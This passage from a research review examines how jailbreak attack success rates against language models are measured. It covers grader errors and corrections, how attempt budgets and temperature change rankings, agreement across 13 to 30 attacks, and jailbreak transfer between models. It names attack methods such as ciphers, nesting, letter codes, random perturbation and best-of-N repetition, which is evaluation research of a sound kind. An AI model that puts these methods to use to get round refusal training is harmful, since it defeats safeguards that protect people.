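These comparisons either pool the tested models or use only one, so they can't show whether a grader treats some models more leniently than others. Schwinn and colleagues looked at this directly. They ran five attacks on four models with published weights, ranging from 1 to 32 billion parameters, using 100 requests from HarmBench. A StrongREJECT classifier screened the responses, and people then labelled 6,642 of those it had flagged. They judged 1,437 of them harmful, or about 22%. (The paper prints 78%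 beside that count and 22% beside the 5,205 harmless responses, evidently by mistake.)

Schwinn and colleagues then tested four other graders against the human labels. They used a subset of 2,746 responses, half harmful and half harmless for each pairing of model and attack, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time. Among responses to plain requests, the HarmBench classifier correctly labeled 45% of those from Llama 3.1 8B and 58% of those from the larger Gemma 27B. JailJudge did little better on Llama's responses. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, its ability to separate harmful responses from harmless ones ranged from 0.48 to 0.64, depending on the attack.

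Using several graders at once didn't solve the problem. On some requests the graders agreed almost unanimously and were still mostly wrong. Agreement between two graders is weak evidence that either is accurate, because they may make the same mistakes.

These results look far worse than the 90% accuracy that Gao found for the same HarmBench classifier, probably in large part because of how the responses were selected. People labelled only responses that one grader had already flagged. That left out the clear refusals, which almost any grader gets right, and kept the harmless responses that look harmful. The accuracies therefore apply to contested cases rather than typical ones. They also don't measure how many successes the screening grader missed, because nobody read the responses it rejected. The 13-point gap between Llama and Gemma still suggests that a grader's errors may depend on the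 model being tested, though the gap would probably be a different size in an ordinary sample.

One likely cause is the way models phrase their answers. Gao took responses that the graders had correctly flagged and added a one-sentence refusal to the start, leaving the harmful text intact. This changed the verdicts of the three general language models in 39% to 88% of cases, and those of the HarmBench classifier in 0.4%. When two people checked a sample of the altered responses, the opening refusal misled one of them in two cases. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, similarly found that small changes that didn't affect a response's safety could raise the share of harmful responses a grader missed by as much as 24 percentage points. Such graders would overstate the resistance of any model that habitually apologises before it complies, like model P in the earlier example.

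Grading errors also depend on the attack. One of the five attacks in *A Coin Flip for Safety* makes small random changes to a request and tries again, up to 10,000 times. Each attempt is another chance for the grader to mistake a harmless response for a successful jailbreak. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that if a grader makes this mistake on 1% of failed responses and the errors are independent, 50 attempts per request produce an ASR of 39.5% even when no attempt succeeds. On Gemma 3 1B, the random-change attack had the highest ASR of those compared, but the lowest after Schwinn and colleagues multiplied each ASR by the grader's precision.

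### Convincing but wrong answers

A model can comply with a request and give a specific, convincing answer that is wrong. Wu and colleagues built a grader called SEAV to catch such answers. It splits a response into steps, checks each step by web search, checks that the steps are in a workable order, and then scores how well someone could follow them.

They used it to regrade responses labelled as successful jailbreaks in four public datasets. All of the responses described procedures with several steps.

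| Dataset | Successes regraded | Reclassified as invalid |
|---|---|---|
| JailbreakBench | 51 | 51.0% |
| WildGuardMix | 49 | 34.7% |
| GPTFuzz | 68 | 22.1% |
| JailbreakQR | 77 | 0% |

The samples are small, and the percentages measure only how often SEAV disagreed with the original labels. Nobody independently established which was right in each case. But a second test also suggests that ordinary graders reward plausibility. Wu and colleagues gathered 154 answers that models had written to look harmful but contain deliberate errors. The StrongREJECT rubric passed 96% of them, and four other graders passed between 57% and 82%. SEAV did better but still passed 42%.

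SEAV mainly checks what a response contains rather than what it leaves out. A later audit found that vague instructions could pass even though they lacked the details needed to carry them out.

Whether a false answer should count as a successful attack depends on the purpose of the test. Useless instructions are a failed attack if the test is meant to assess immediate danger, but a successful one if it is meant to check whether refusal training held. Wu and colleagues accept that for some requests, such as those about weapons of mass destruction, any response other than a refusal is a failure of the model, however inaccurate.

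If a grader counts only correct answers as successful attacks, a less capable model will look more resistant because it makes more mistakes, even if it refuses no more often. Huang and colleagues saw something similar when they required complete answers. Smaller models sometimes had lower ASRs because they couldn't follow complicated attack prompts and produced incoherent or irrelevant text. A strict grader can thus remove one source of error but make the score depend partly on capability.

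### When a correction restores the order

Once people agree on a definition of success, they can measure a grader's errors and correct for them. In this invented example, the grader finds 90% of the real successes on both models, but it wrongly counts 25% of the failed attempts on model A as successes, compared with only 5% on model B.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 10% | 20% |
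| Sensitivity | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| False-positive rate | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Real successes flagged | 9.0% | 18.0% |
| Failures wrongly flagged | 22.5% | 4.0% |
| Observed ASR | 31.5% | 22.0% |

Attackers succeed twice as often on B as on A, but A has the higher measured attack success rate (ASR) because the grader wrongly counts 22.5% of all attempts on A as successes.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies a standard correction from epidemiology to language-model graders. If p is the observed rate, t the sensitivity and f the false-positive rate, the estimated true rate is

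$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{p - f}{t - f}$$

For A this gives (0.315 - 0.25) / (0.90 - 0.25) = 0.10, and for B (0.22 - 0.05) / (0.90 - 0.05) = 0.20. These match the true rates, so A and B are now in the right order.

This correction works only because it uses each model's own error rates. If a tester instead uses the average false-positive rate of 0.15 for both models, the corrected rates are 22% for A and about 9% for B. The order is still wrong, and the gap has grown from 9.5 points to nearly 13. Using the same error rates for every model cannot fix the order, because the correction then applies the same increasing linear function to every score. If the error rates are equal across models, the raw scores already rank the models correctly, apart from sampling error, and the correction only changes the size of the gaps.

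*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that a grader's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones can differ between models, though it tested exam questions rather than jailbreaks. On biology questions, one grader's sensitivity exceeded its false-positive rate by 0.09 for answers from Gemma 3 12B and by 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5 7B. In the harder of the two subjects studied, using the same correction for the models being compared led to a confident but wrong conclusion about which was more accurate.

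Gao and Schwinn and colleagues use a simpler correction, which multiplies the ASR by the grader's precision. This removes false positives but doesn't add back the successes the grader missed. In the example, it gives 9% for A and 18% for B. Both figures are too low, but their order is right because the grader detects the same share of each model's successes. If the grader found only 40% of B's successes, the corrected figures would be 9% and 8%, and the order would be wrong again. The same limit appears in Gao's results, where multiplying by precision lowers the HarmBench classifier's 53% to 44%, close to the human figure of 45%, but leaves Qwen2.5-7B at about 8%.

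The full correction also requires the grader to do better than chance. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) states this condition as a true-positive rate (t) above the false-positive rate (f). The HarmBench classifier, with 45% accuracy on Llama's contested responses, would fail it. A grader only slightly better than chance is also a problem, because dividing by a small t - f magnifies every error in the estimates.

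Estimating a grader's error rates reliably takes many human labels, which must cover both the responses it flagged and those it rejected. If people label 100 failed attempts on each of models A and B, sampling error in the two false-positive rates alone would give the corrected 10-point gap a 95% margin of about ±12 points, too wide to say which model is safer. With 400 failed attempts per model, the margin falls to about ±6 points. For 20 models, that would take 8,000 labels for a single attack, more than Schwinn and colleagues collected for all five of their attacks.

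## How much comes from the number of attempts and the settings?

Two teams with a perfect grader could still get different scores for the same model if they allowed different numbers of attempts or used different settings. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that what an ASR estimates depends partly on the rule for combining several attempts at one request, along with the success criterion, the requests and the attack conditions. They say ASRs can be compared only if the quantities being estimated are comparable, which they call conceptual coherence, and each ASR measures its quantity validly. Fixing grading errors helps meet the second condition, but it can't make the quantities comparable when teams combine attempts by different rules.

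*Catastrophic Jailbreak of Open-source LLMs via Exploiting Generation* (2023) reported that an attack that only varies the model's generation settings succeeded on 89% of requests to Llama 2 13B, compared with 31% for an automated search. But the first attack collected 392 responses to each request and kept the most promising one, while the second got a single response to its final prompt. If a model complies with a request only 1% of the time, 392 attempts have a 98% chance of producing at least one compliant answer. The 58-point gap therefore doesn't show which attack is better.

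Some papers change the denominator instead. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) divides confirmed jailbreaks by attempts, so a request attacked in several ways counts several times. In the five-request toy example at the start, this rule gave 25%, while counting requests gave 60%.

### How success grows with attempts

Suppose a model complies with a request with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. It refuses once with probability 1 - p and K times in a row with probability (1 - p)^K. The probability that it complies at least once is therefore

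$$P(\text{success within } K) = 1-(1-p)^K$$

The expected ASR for a set of requests is the average of this expression over the requests, each with its own p. With one attempt, it is the average p. As the number of attempts grows, it approaches the share of requests for which p is above zero.

The ranking of two models can therefore reverse as the number of attempts grows. In an invented example, model A has a 1% chance of complying with any request on each attempt. Model B has a 50% chance on each attempt for a tenth of the requests and never complies with the rest.

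| Attempts per request | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 5.0% |
| 5 | 4.9% | 9.7% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 10.0% |
| 11 | 10.5% | 10.0% |
| 90 | 59.5% | 10.0% |

B looks weaker up to the tenth attempt, and A looks weaker from the eleventh. Both rankings are correct, because the first row describes the risk from people who ask once, while the last row describes how many of the requests a persistent attacker can eventually get answered.

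If a tester instead reports the budget needed to reach a fixed success rate, much as *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* does with dollars, the choice of target rate can still decide which model looks safer. Breaking 5% of the requests takes one attempt per request on B and six on A, but breaking half of them takes 69 on A and is impossible on B.

Real models lie somewhere between A and B. Some of the clearest figures come from tests of prompt injection, a related attack that hides instructions in material the model reads. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates of 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for 100. If every test case had the same 4.7% chance and attempts were independent, the formula would give 38% for ten and 99% for 100. The measured rates are lower, probably because some cases are much harder than others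 or because the attempts aren't independent. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) notes that near-identical repeats, independently varied prompts and adaptive attacks produce different curves.

Comparing scores across budgets can reverse a ranking even when the models never change places. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes these results for three models:

| Model | 1 attempt | Within 15 attempts |
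|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% |

The order is the same in both columns, but anyone who compared 15 attempts on Opus 4.8 with one attempt on Sol would wrongly conclude that Opus 4.8 was weaker. Readers could easily make this mistake because developers report results differently. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.8 gives prompt-injection results for several budgets, while OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 gives a single score.

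### Asking again without a jailbreak

Chouldechova and colleagues tested how much repetition alone contributes. They sent 100 plain requests from MaliciousInstruct to Llama 2 models and collected 49 responses to each request under each of 49 combinations of generation settings. On the 13B model, the ASR for a single response stayed at about 20%, except at the highest temperatures. The share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 responses rose steadily as the settings made the output more random.

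More randomness made many requests less likely to succeed, but it also raised others from almost no chance of success to a slight one. Suppose one request falls from 60% to 50% while five others rise from 0% to 2%. The average success rate for a single attempt doesn't change, but over 49 attempts the first request is still almost certain to succeed at least once, and each of the other five now has a 63% chance.

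This makes plain repetition a strong baseline for judging jailbreaks. On another set of 160 requests, Chouldechova and colleagues got an attack success rate of 83% from Llama 2 7B by repeating each request 50 times at a very high temperature. The best of 17 jailbreaks in an earlier study reached 88% with a similar number of attempts, and most of the others stayed below 60%. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different graders. Many of the 160 requests were also barely harmful, and the earlier study reported a 31% success rate from making each request once without a jailbreak.

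Nguyen and colleagues ran a similar test with 50 AdvBench requests, sending each one unchanged to Llama 2-7B 100 times at a temperature of 0.8. The ASR was 100% under the list of refusal phrases, 80% under the trained classifier and 50% under the StrongREJECT rubric. With one response per request, it had been zero under all three. Some of the increase must come from false positives, which accumulate over many attempts, and the responses included incoherent text. But one author read the responses informally and estimated an ASR of about 42%, close to the rubric's 50%, so much of the increase is probably real.

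A model that scores zero on a small test with one attempt per request may still be jailbroken on about half the requests when each is tried 100 times. If each attempt had a 0.7% chance of success, about half the requests would succeed within 100 attempts, but a single attempt at each of 50 requests would produce no successes about 70% of the time.

Randomness also affects the verdict on each request. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) compared single responses from Llama 3.1 8B with the overall result from many samples. The two agreed 98.7% of the time when the model always chose its most likely next word, but only 90.3% at a temperature of 1. This matters most for claims about particular requests, because many of the errors cancel out in an average over hundreds.

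Other settings can have much larger effects. SiliconANGLE (2026) describes a Cisco report in which multi-turn attacks succeeded against Grok 4.1 Fast 88.3% of the time with its reasoning mode off and 43.5% with it on. More sampling would not remove this difference of about 45 points, which could easily change a model's place in a ranking. A score therefore applies only to the mode in which the model was tested.

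### Predicting success at large budgets

Testing every request thousands of times is expensive. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, instead estimate the ASR at a large budget from a smaller one. They assume that the success probabilities of the requests follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. Averaging the earlier formula over this distribution gives, for a large budget N,

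$$\mathrm{ASR}_N \approx 1-\frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\,N^{-\alpha}$$

Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that aren't whole, and the fraction is constant for a given model, attack and grader. Each tenfold increase in attempts multiplies the share of unbroken requests by 10^(-α), so the success rate grows slowly when the exponent α is small. The exponent is small when many requests have a per-attempt success probability very close to zero.

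Feng and colleagues tried three attacks on GPT-4.1 mini and Llama 3.1 8B, using 159 HarmBench requests and two graders. Their predictions from 100 attempts differed from the measured attack success rate (ASR) at 1,000 attempts by an average of 1.66 percentage points. A simpler method, which puts each request's observed success rate p into 1 - (1 - p)^K for K attempts, was off by 12.04 points. If the first 100 attempts at a request all fail, this method predicts that further attempts will fail too.

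The beta distribution passed their test of fit in nine of the 12 combinations. But it implies that every request breaks eventually, which would be badly wrong for a model like B. Feng and colleagues describe an extension that treats a share of requests as unbreakable, so the curve levels off below 100%.

On GPT-4.1 mini, an attack that randomly changes letters and capitalization had a lower success rate on the first attempt than one that adds text written by a specially trained model, but a higher success rate by the 15th attempt.

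In Feng and colleagues' results, the ranking of the two *models* also reverses under the random-letter attack between one attempt and 1,000. The one-attempt figures below are calculated from the fitted parameters, while they measured the 1,000-attempt figures.

| Grader | Attempts | GPT-4.1 mini | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 1 | 15% | 5% |
| HarmBench classifier | 1,000 | 92.6% | 97.6% |
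| GPT-4.1 mini as grader | 1 | 13% | 3% |
| GPT-4.1 mini as grader | 1,000 | 88.6% | 88.0% |

Under the HarmBench classifier, the fitted curves cross at about 50 attempts. GPT-4.1 mini looks three times as vulnerable on the first attempt but slightly safer after 1,000. The final gap is only about eight of the 159 requests, and the models had different limits on response length. Under the other grader, the two models are almost equal after 1,000 attempts. With the other two attacks, the models rank the same way at both budgets, whichever grader is used. So real models can switch order as A and B do, but they clearly do so in only one of the six comparisons here.

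### Requiring every attempt to succeed

*The Great Pretender* (Monteuuis, Chen and Petit, 2026) proposes the opposite rule, under which a jailbreak counts only if it succeeds on all k evaluations. It adapts Feng and colleagues' approach by replacing 1 - (1 - p)^k with p^k. With two attempts, the invented model A would score 0.01% and B 2.5%. B would look weaker however many successes the tester required, because attacks on its few weak spots succeed much more reliably.

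Monteuuis and colleagues ran four attacks on five models with published weights. Raising the number of evaluations from 1 to 10 lowered the attack success rate by 12 to 24 percentage points but didn't change the ranking of the attacks. When they set the grader's temperature to zero, the extra evaluations had no effect. The drop therefore came from the grader's inconsistent verdicts, not from greater resistance in the models. With ten evaluations, raising the grader's temperature from 0 to 1 cut the success rate of one multi-turn attack from 86% to 32%.

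The tested model's temperature had less effect, changing scores by at most 18 points in no consistent direction. Changing the random seed usually moved scores by no more than 20 points, though in one case the spread was 50. That was partly because the evaluation used only ten requests, so one different result changed the score by 10 points.

### Variants of one attack

An attacker with several attempts may also try different versions of an attack. Nguyen and colleagues compared an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request with a science-fiction template, both on Vicuna. Rewriting led 64% to 32% when it could run five parallel searches of up to five rounds each and the template got one response. When they cut rewriting to a single search and gave the template five responses, the template led 66% to 16%.

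The second comparison limited both attacks to five responses per request, but it also reduced rewriting from five starting points to one, so the experiment can't show how much each change contributed. It tested only two attacks on one model, so it doesn't show that changing the budget would change how models rank.

*Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* proposes two measures of how far a headline score depends on the chosen variant. The Variant Sensitivity Measure (VSM) is the gap between the best and the average variant, as a share of the best:

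$$\mathrm{VSM}=\frac{\text{best ASR}-\text{mean ASR}}{\text{best ASR}}$$

A VSM of 0 means that all variants work equally well, and a VSM near 1 means that the best one works far better than most. Union Coverage is the share of requests on which at least one variant succeeds. For example, nine variants of an attack that refines its prompts had a best ASR of 69% on Mistral-7B and a mean of 39.7%, giving a VSM of 0.425. Their Union Coverage was 88%.

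Both measures depend on which variants the researchers include. In a second attack, the model first learns a letter code from examples and then receives the request in that code. The attack's 36 variants have a VSM of 0.80 on Mistral, but many of them hardly work. The VSM drops to 0.19 when only the six variants whose code leaves every letter unchanged are kept. Those six include the most successful variant. Union Coverage can only grow as researchers add variants, and some of that growth may come from having more attempts. Comparing the 36 variants with 36 repeats of the best one would show how much the variety adds.

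For judging resistance as a property of models, it matters more whether the variants rank the *models* differently. The published results allow a check:

| Attack | Model | Best ASR | Mean ASR | Union Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt refinement | Qwen3-0.6B | 75% | 51.6% | 93% |
| Prompt refinement | Mistral-7B | 69% | 39.7% | 88% |
| Letter code | Mistral-7B | 81% | 15.9% | 100% |
| Letter code | Qwen3-0.6B | 52% | 7.1% | 85% |
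| Letter code | Llama 3.1 8B | 17% | 2.7% | 43% |

Within each attack, the models rank in the same order on all three measures, and mostly in the same order on the individual variants. The main exception is a group of six letter-code variants in which Llama did no better than Qwen and usually slightly worse, though by at most five requests in 100. In the earlier equation, the choice of variant mostly changes the shift that all models share.

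For Qwen and Mistral, the choice of attack matters more than its settings. Attacks succeeded more often on Qwen than on Mistral in all nine variants of prompt refinement, but in none of the 36 letter-code variants. Averaging over more settings of either attack would not settle which model is more resistant.

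## Do different kinds of attack find the same models weak?

Qwen and Mistral swapped ranks between two attacks, while six of the eight attacks that Nguyen and colleagues tested gave three models the same ranking. Two or three models are too few to show which result is more typical. That requires testing many models against many attacks and treating each attack as a separate test of resistance. HarmBench published a much larger comparison in 2024. More recently, Xu and colleagues reported the attack success rate (ASR) of 13 attacks on ten models released between 2023 and 2025. They compare the attacks' strength and the models' averages, but not how similarly the attacks rank the models. The rank correlations below are newly calculated from their table.

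### Thirteen attacks on ten models

Two of the attacks illustrate the calculation. The first uses another language model to refine the prompt repeatedly. The second rewrites the request and nests it inside a task that looks harmless. The model with the lowest attack success rate (ASR) is ranked 1.

| Model | Refining | Rank | Nesting | Rank | Squared difference in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
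| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 14.0% | 1 | 79.5% | 5 | 16 |
| o1-mini | 16.5% | 2 | 68.5% | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 37.0% | 3 | 66.0% | 3 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-Max | 47.5% | 4 | 0.0% | 1 | 9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 51.0% | 5 | 82.0% | 7 | 4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 54.0% | 6 | 86.5% | 9 | 9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 54.5% | 7 | 27.0% | 2 | 25 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67.5% | 8 | 83.0% | 8 | 0 |
| Mistral-7B | 79.5% | 9 | 91.0% | 10 | 1 |
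| Qwen3-235B | 80.0% | 10 | 81.0% | 6 | 16 |

The squared differences add up to 84. For n models without ties, the rank correlation is

$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1-\frac{6\times 84}{10\times 99} = 0.49$$

The average rank correlation over all 78 pairs of attacks is also 0.49. The correlations range from -0.03 to 0.85, and only two are below zero. With ten models, a correlation has to reach about 0.65 to differ significantly from zero, and about a quarter of them do.

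So the attacks agree moderately. Small samples can't explain much of the disagreement. Most scores move in steps of half a percentage point, which suggests about 200 requests per score and a sampling margin of at most 7 points, whereas the models often differ by 50 points under a single attack. The columns also use the same HarmBench requests, so 0.49 probably overstates how much of the variation comes from the model alone.

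Most of the agreement between attacks comes from three models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash have average ASRs below 24%, while the other seven average between 35% and 62%. Among those seven, the mean rank correlation is only 0.12. Part of the drop occurs because leaving out the models with the lowest ASRs narrows the range, which in itself lowers the correlation. Still, anyone choosing among the seven would learn little about how they rank under one attack from how they rank under another.

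Averaging over attacks helps. If r is the mean correlation between single attacks, the Spearman–Brown formula predicts the correlation between the average of k attacks and the average of k others like them:

$$r_k = \frac{k\,r}{1+(k-1)\,r}$$

For 13 attacks this gives 0.93 across the ten models and 0.65 across the seven. But people who rely on a low ASR usually want to know how a model will do against one new attack, not against another 13. By the same reasoning, the average result over 13 attacks would correlate with the result of one new attack at about 0.67 across the ten models and 0.28 across the seven.

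Attacks of the same broad kind correlate only slightly better with each other than with other attacks, so there is little sign that models have a separate defence against each kind. Nine of the 78 pairs of attacks belong to the same type in Xu and colleagues' classification, and these correlate at 0.52 on average, compared with 0.49 for the other 69. Correlations among the four attacks that rely on strategies people designed, such as persuasion or nesting, range from 0.28 to 0.85. Nine pairs are too few to rule out a modest effect of attack type, and a different classification might reveal one.

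Results from an attack that writes requests in cipher agree least with those from the other attacks, at 0.22 on average. The cipher attack succeeded on only 9.5% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo, while an attack with mutated templates succeeded 92.5% of the time. GPT-3.5 Turbo is an older model and may have been bad at reading ciphers. Differences in access to the models can also distort an attack's results. One attack, which searches for prompts using the probabilities that a model assigns to its next words, succeeded at least 91% of the time on six models and at most 5% on the other four. Xu and colleagues attribute the low rates to better safety training, but some commercial services hide those probabilities, which would also weaken the attack.

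### Strong models with narrow weaknesses

Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreak Foundry*, tested more attacks under tighter control. They used AI coding agents to rebuild 30 published attacks, then ran all of them on ten models, using AdvBench requests and GPT-4o as the only grader. Under the original papers' settings, the rebuilt attacks' success rates differed from the published ones by 5.7 percentage points on average.

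GPT-3.5 Turbo was weak against all 30 attacks, with an ASR of at least 50% under each. Results for the stronger models varied much more from attack to attack. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, had a mean ASR of 9%, and half the attacks never succeeded on it, but one that makes the model reconstruct a hidden request step by step worked 82% of the time. GPT-5.1 had a mean ASR of 29.5%. Six attacks never succeeded on it, while two variants of another attack had ASRs of 94% and 90%.

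Broad vulnerability to jailbreaking therefore looks more like a single property than resistance does. A model with little refusal training fails most tests, so different tests give similar results. A model that resists most attacks may still have a weakness that only one or two attacks expose.

The type of attack can also reverse the order of two models. Fang and colleagues report these mean ASRs for attacks that try many independent variants and for attacks that adapt to the model's replies:

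| Type of attack | GPT-4 | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent variants | 45.0% | 50.9% |
| Adaptive | 71.5% | 26.8% |

GPT-5.1 looks slightly weaker in the first row and much stronger in the second. But the first row includes only five attacks, and two of them are the variants that scored 94% and 90% on GPT-5.1. The other three must average about 24% on that model. The reversal may therefore come from one unusual attack rather than from a general effect of trying independent variants.

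Adaptive attackers often break defences that pass a fixed set of tests. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that expert-guided search found roughly ten times as many widely effective jailbreaks as random search on two susceptible models. Neither method found any on Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5, so at this coarse level both methods identified the same models as weak.

### Refusing plain requests and resisting attacks

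Testing a model with undisguised harmful requests takes much less work than running 30 attacks on it. The simpler test can replace the attacks only if both rank models in the same order.

Tong, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *ForesightSafety Bench*, tested 18 models on six kinds of harmful content, first with plain requests and then with five jailbreak methods. They describe a substantial reshuffling of the safety rankings. These eight models show the range:

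| Model | ASR, plain requests | ASR, under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0% | 4.3% |
| Qwen3-Max | 0.3% | 11.1% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.3% | 30.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.0% | 0.3% |
| GLM-4.7 | 3.0% | 2.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.3% | 33.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 11.7% | 45.3% |

The rank correlation between the two columns, calculated from the published averages, is about 0.30 across all 18 models. The correlation is zero without Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, the two weakest models on both tests.

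Refusing plain requests and resisting attacks may still be related, but plain requests have become too easy to separate most of these models. Judging from the percentages, each model received about 300 plain requests, so the 16 remaining models each gave between zero and ten harmful answers. One or two answers could move a model several places in the ranking.

A second set of requests, on scientific subjects, has the opposite problem. The grader counted between 23% and 29% of each of the thirteen models' responses to the plain requests as harmful. Under attack, the rates ranged from 1.6% to 55.3%. The rank correlation is -0.62, so the models with the best plain scores tended to do worst under attack. But 11 of the plain scores lie within 2.4 points of one another, so their order is mostly chance. Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 24.8% to 1.6% when the attacks were added. Tong and colleagues suggest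 that ordinary scientific questions can work like jailbreaks. The grader may also have counted legitimate scientific answers as harmful, and the disguises may have made the model refuse questions it would otherwise have answered.

Other tests have found the same effect. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) reports that attacks raised the share of unsafe responses from 11.1% to 18.7% overall, but lowered it for Gemma 4 31B Instruct, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6. The benchmark's "Resilience Gap" is the difference between the rates with and without attacks.

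A small gap between a model's harmful response rates with and without a jailbreak can mean that the model resists the attack, or that it already refused few harmful requests. In *Measuring the Wrong Thing*, Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026) sent 100 harmful requests to several models with and without a jailbreak template. The template raised the harmful response rate from 5% to 27% for Llama 3.1 8B, a gap of 22 points, and from 68% to 70% for a Mistral model, a gap of 2 points. Judged by the gap alone, the Mistral model would look far more resistant, although it gave harmful responses to the jailbreaks more than twice as often.

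*Fast Proxies for LLM Robustness Evaluation* (Beyer, Schuchardt and colleagues, 2025) compared tests that need little compute with a full set of attacks. Plain requests, and attacks that alter the numbers a model uses to represent its input, predicted how models ranked under the full set with a correlation of 0.94. This result may differ from that of *ForesightSafety Bench* because the two studies tested different models. Plain requests can rank models well when some still comply often, but not when nearly all refuse.

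A refusal also hides what else the model might have written. Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, tried to measure the hidden part. For a prompt x, they define harmful reachability as the total probability of all harmful continuations up to L tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one):

$$H_L(x) = \sum_{y\,:\,J(x,y)=1} p(y \mid x)$$

J is again the grader's verdict, and p is the probability the model assigns to continuation y. The full sum has too many terms to compute, so Kapoor and colleagues follow only the most likely next tokens at each step, which produces a tree of continuations. They then grade the continuation at the end of each branch and add up the probabilities of the harmful ones.

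They tested four models on 100 plain requests from JailbreakBench. When each model always chose its likeliest next token, all four had an ASR of zero. The estimated chance of a harmful continuation was 0.004 for two Qwen2.5 models but 0.211 for Mistral-7B. They then tried 18 jailbreak templates and kept the highest probability from any template, which was about 0.91 for both Qwen models and 0.78 for Mistral. The estimated chance is a much more informative measure of plain refusal than ASR, but by that measure Mistral was the weakest of these three models on plain requests, although it was the strongest under the templates.

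### When jailbreaks transfer between models

Jailbreaks often work on models other than the one they were written for. This suggests that the models share a weakness, but tests may still rank them differently, as in the earlier example of models X and Y.

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, studied 20 models with published weights. They applied 33 jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests and collected ten responses from each model to each of the 10,329 resulting prompts. A grader scored every response from 0 to 1. They define a jailbreak's strength on a model as the mean of its ten scores and its success as the highest of the ten:

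$$\mu = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{j=1}^{10} J_j \qquad\qquad \delta = \max_j J_j$$

Strength measures how reliably a prompt works, and success measures the worst outcome in ten tries. Angell and colleagues used the AUROC to measure how well a prompt's strength on one model predicted a success score of at least 0.5 on another. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen prompt that reached this score on the second model had a higher strength on the first model than a randomly chosen prompt that didn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1.

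Prediction worked better when the two models represented text similarly. To measure similarity, Angell and colleagues gave both models 10,000 harmless prompts and checked whether each model's internal activity placed the same prompts close together. Jailbreaks never transferred poorly between very similar models, though they also transferred well between some dissimilar ones. To test whether similarity causes transfer, they trained one model to imitate another's answers to harmless requests. The two models became more similar, and jailbreaks found on the imitator worked better on the original.

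These results point more to weaknesses shared by related models than to a single scale from weak to strong. On a single scale, a prompt's success on a new model would depend only on the prompt's strength and the model's resistance, not on how similar that model is to a third one. If related models share weaknesses, they also aren't fully independent evidence when tested in the same panel, and three of the ten models in Xu and colleagues' grid are from the Qwen family. Still, *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) found that even separate training runs of the same recipe can produce models that break on different prompts.

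Some of Xu and colleagues' transfer results fit a single scale better. They wrote prompts against four models and tried them on three others. For three of the 13 attacks, the prompts worked better on average on the new models than on the originals. Xu and colleagues think this happened because the original models were sometimes stronger, so prompts that failed on them could still work on a weaker model. The largest average ratio of new to original success rates, 2.62, may be inflated. That attack succeeded on only 2.5% of requests to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the four originals, and dividing by such a small number easily produces a large ratio.

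Helm, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, predicted a model's overall attack success rate (ASR) rather than the outcomes of individual prompts. They converted the responses of 82 models from 24 providers into numbers that represent their meaning, so that models with similar answers lay close together. They then estimated a new model's ASR from the ASRs of nearby models. Even answers to harmless prompts helped to predict it.

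Their best-known result, which uses 50 of 2,622 test prompts, reaches 0.94 at identifying the most susceptible quarter of models. The measure is the area under the precision–recall curve, on which random guessing would score about 0.25 and a perfect method 1. But the method combines the neighbours' scores with the new model's own ASR on the same 50 prompts, and gives that ASR 84% of the weight. Behavioural similarity alone reached 0.87.

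A simpler method in the same study, an item response model, bears more directly on whether resistance is one property, because it gave each AI model a single level of resistance. With ten or more test prompts, it predicted ASRs better than similarity alone. With five, its average error was 12.5 percentage points, and adding similarity and the raw score reduced that to 10.8. One number per model therefore captured much of the variation, but some systematic differences remained. The result is good evidence of agreement across harmful topics. It is much weaker evidence of agreement across kinds of attack, because all the prompts were final messages from multi-turn attacks, sent on their own.

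### One refusal mechanism or several?

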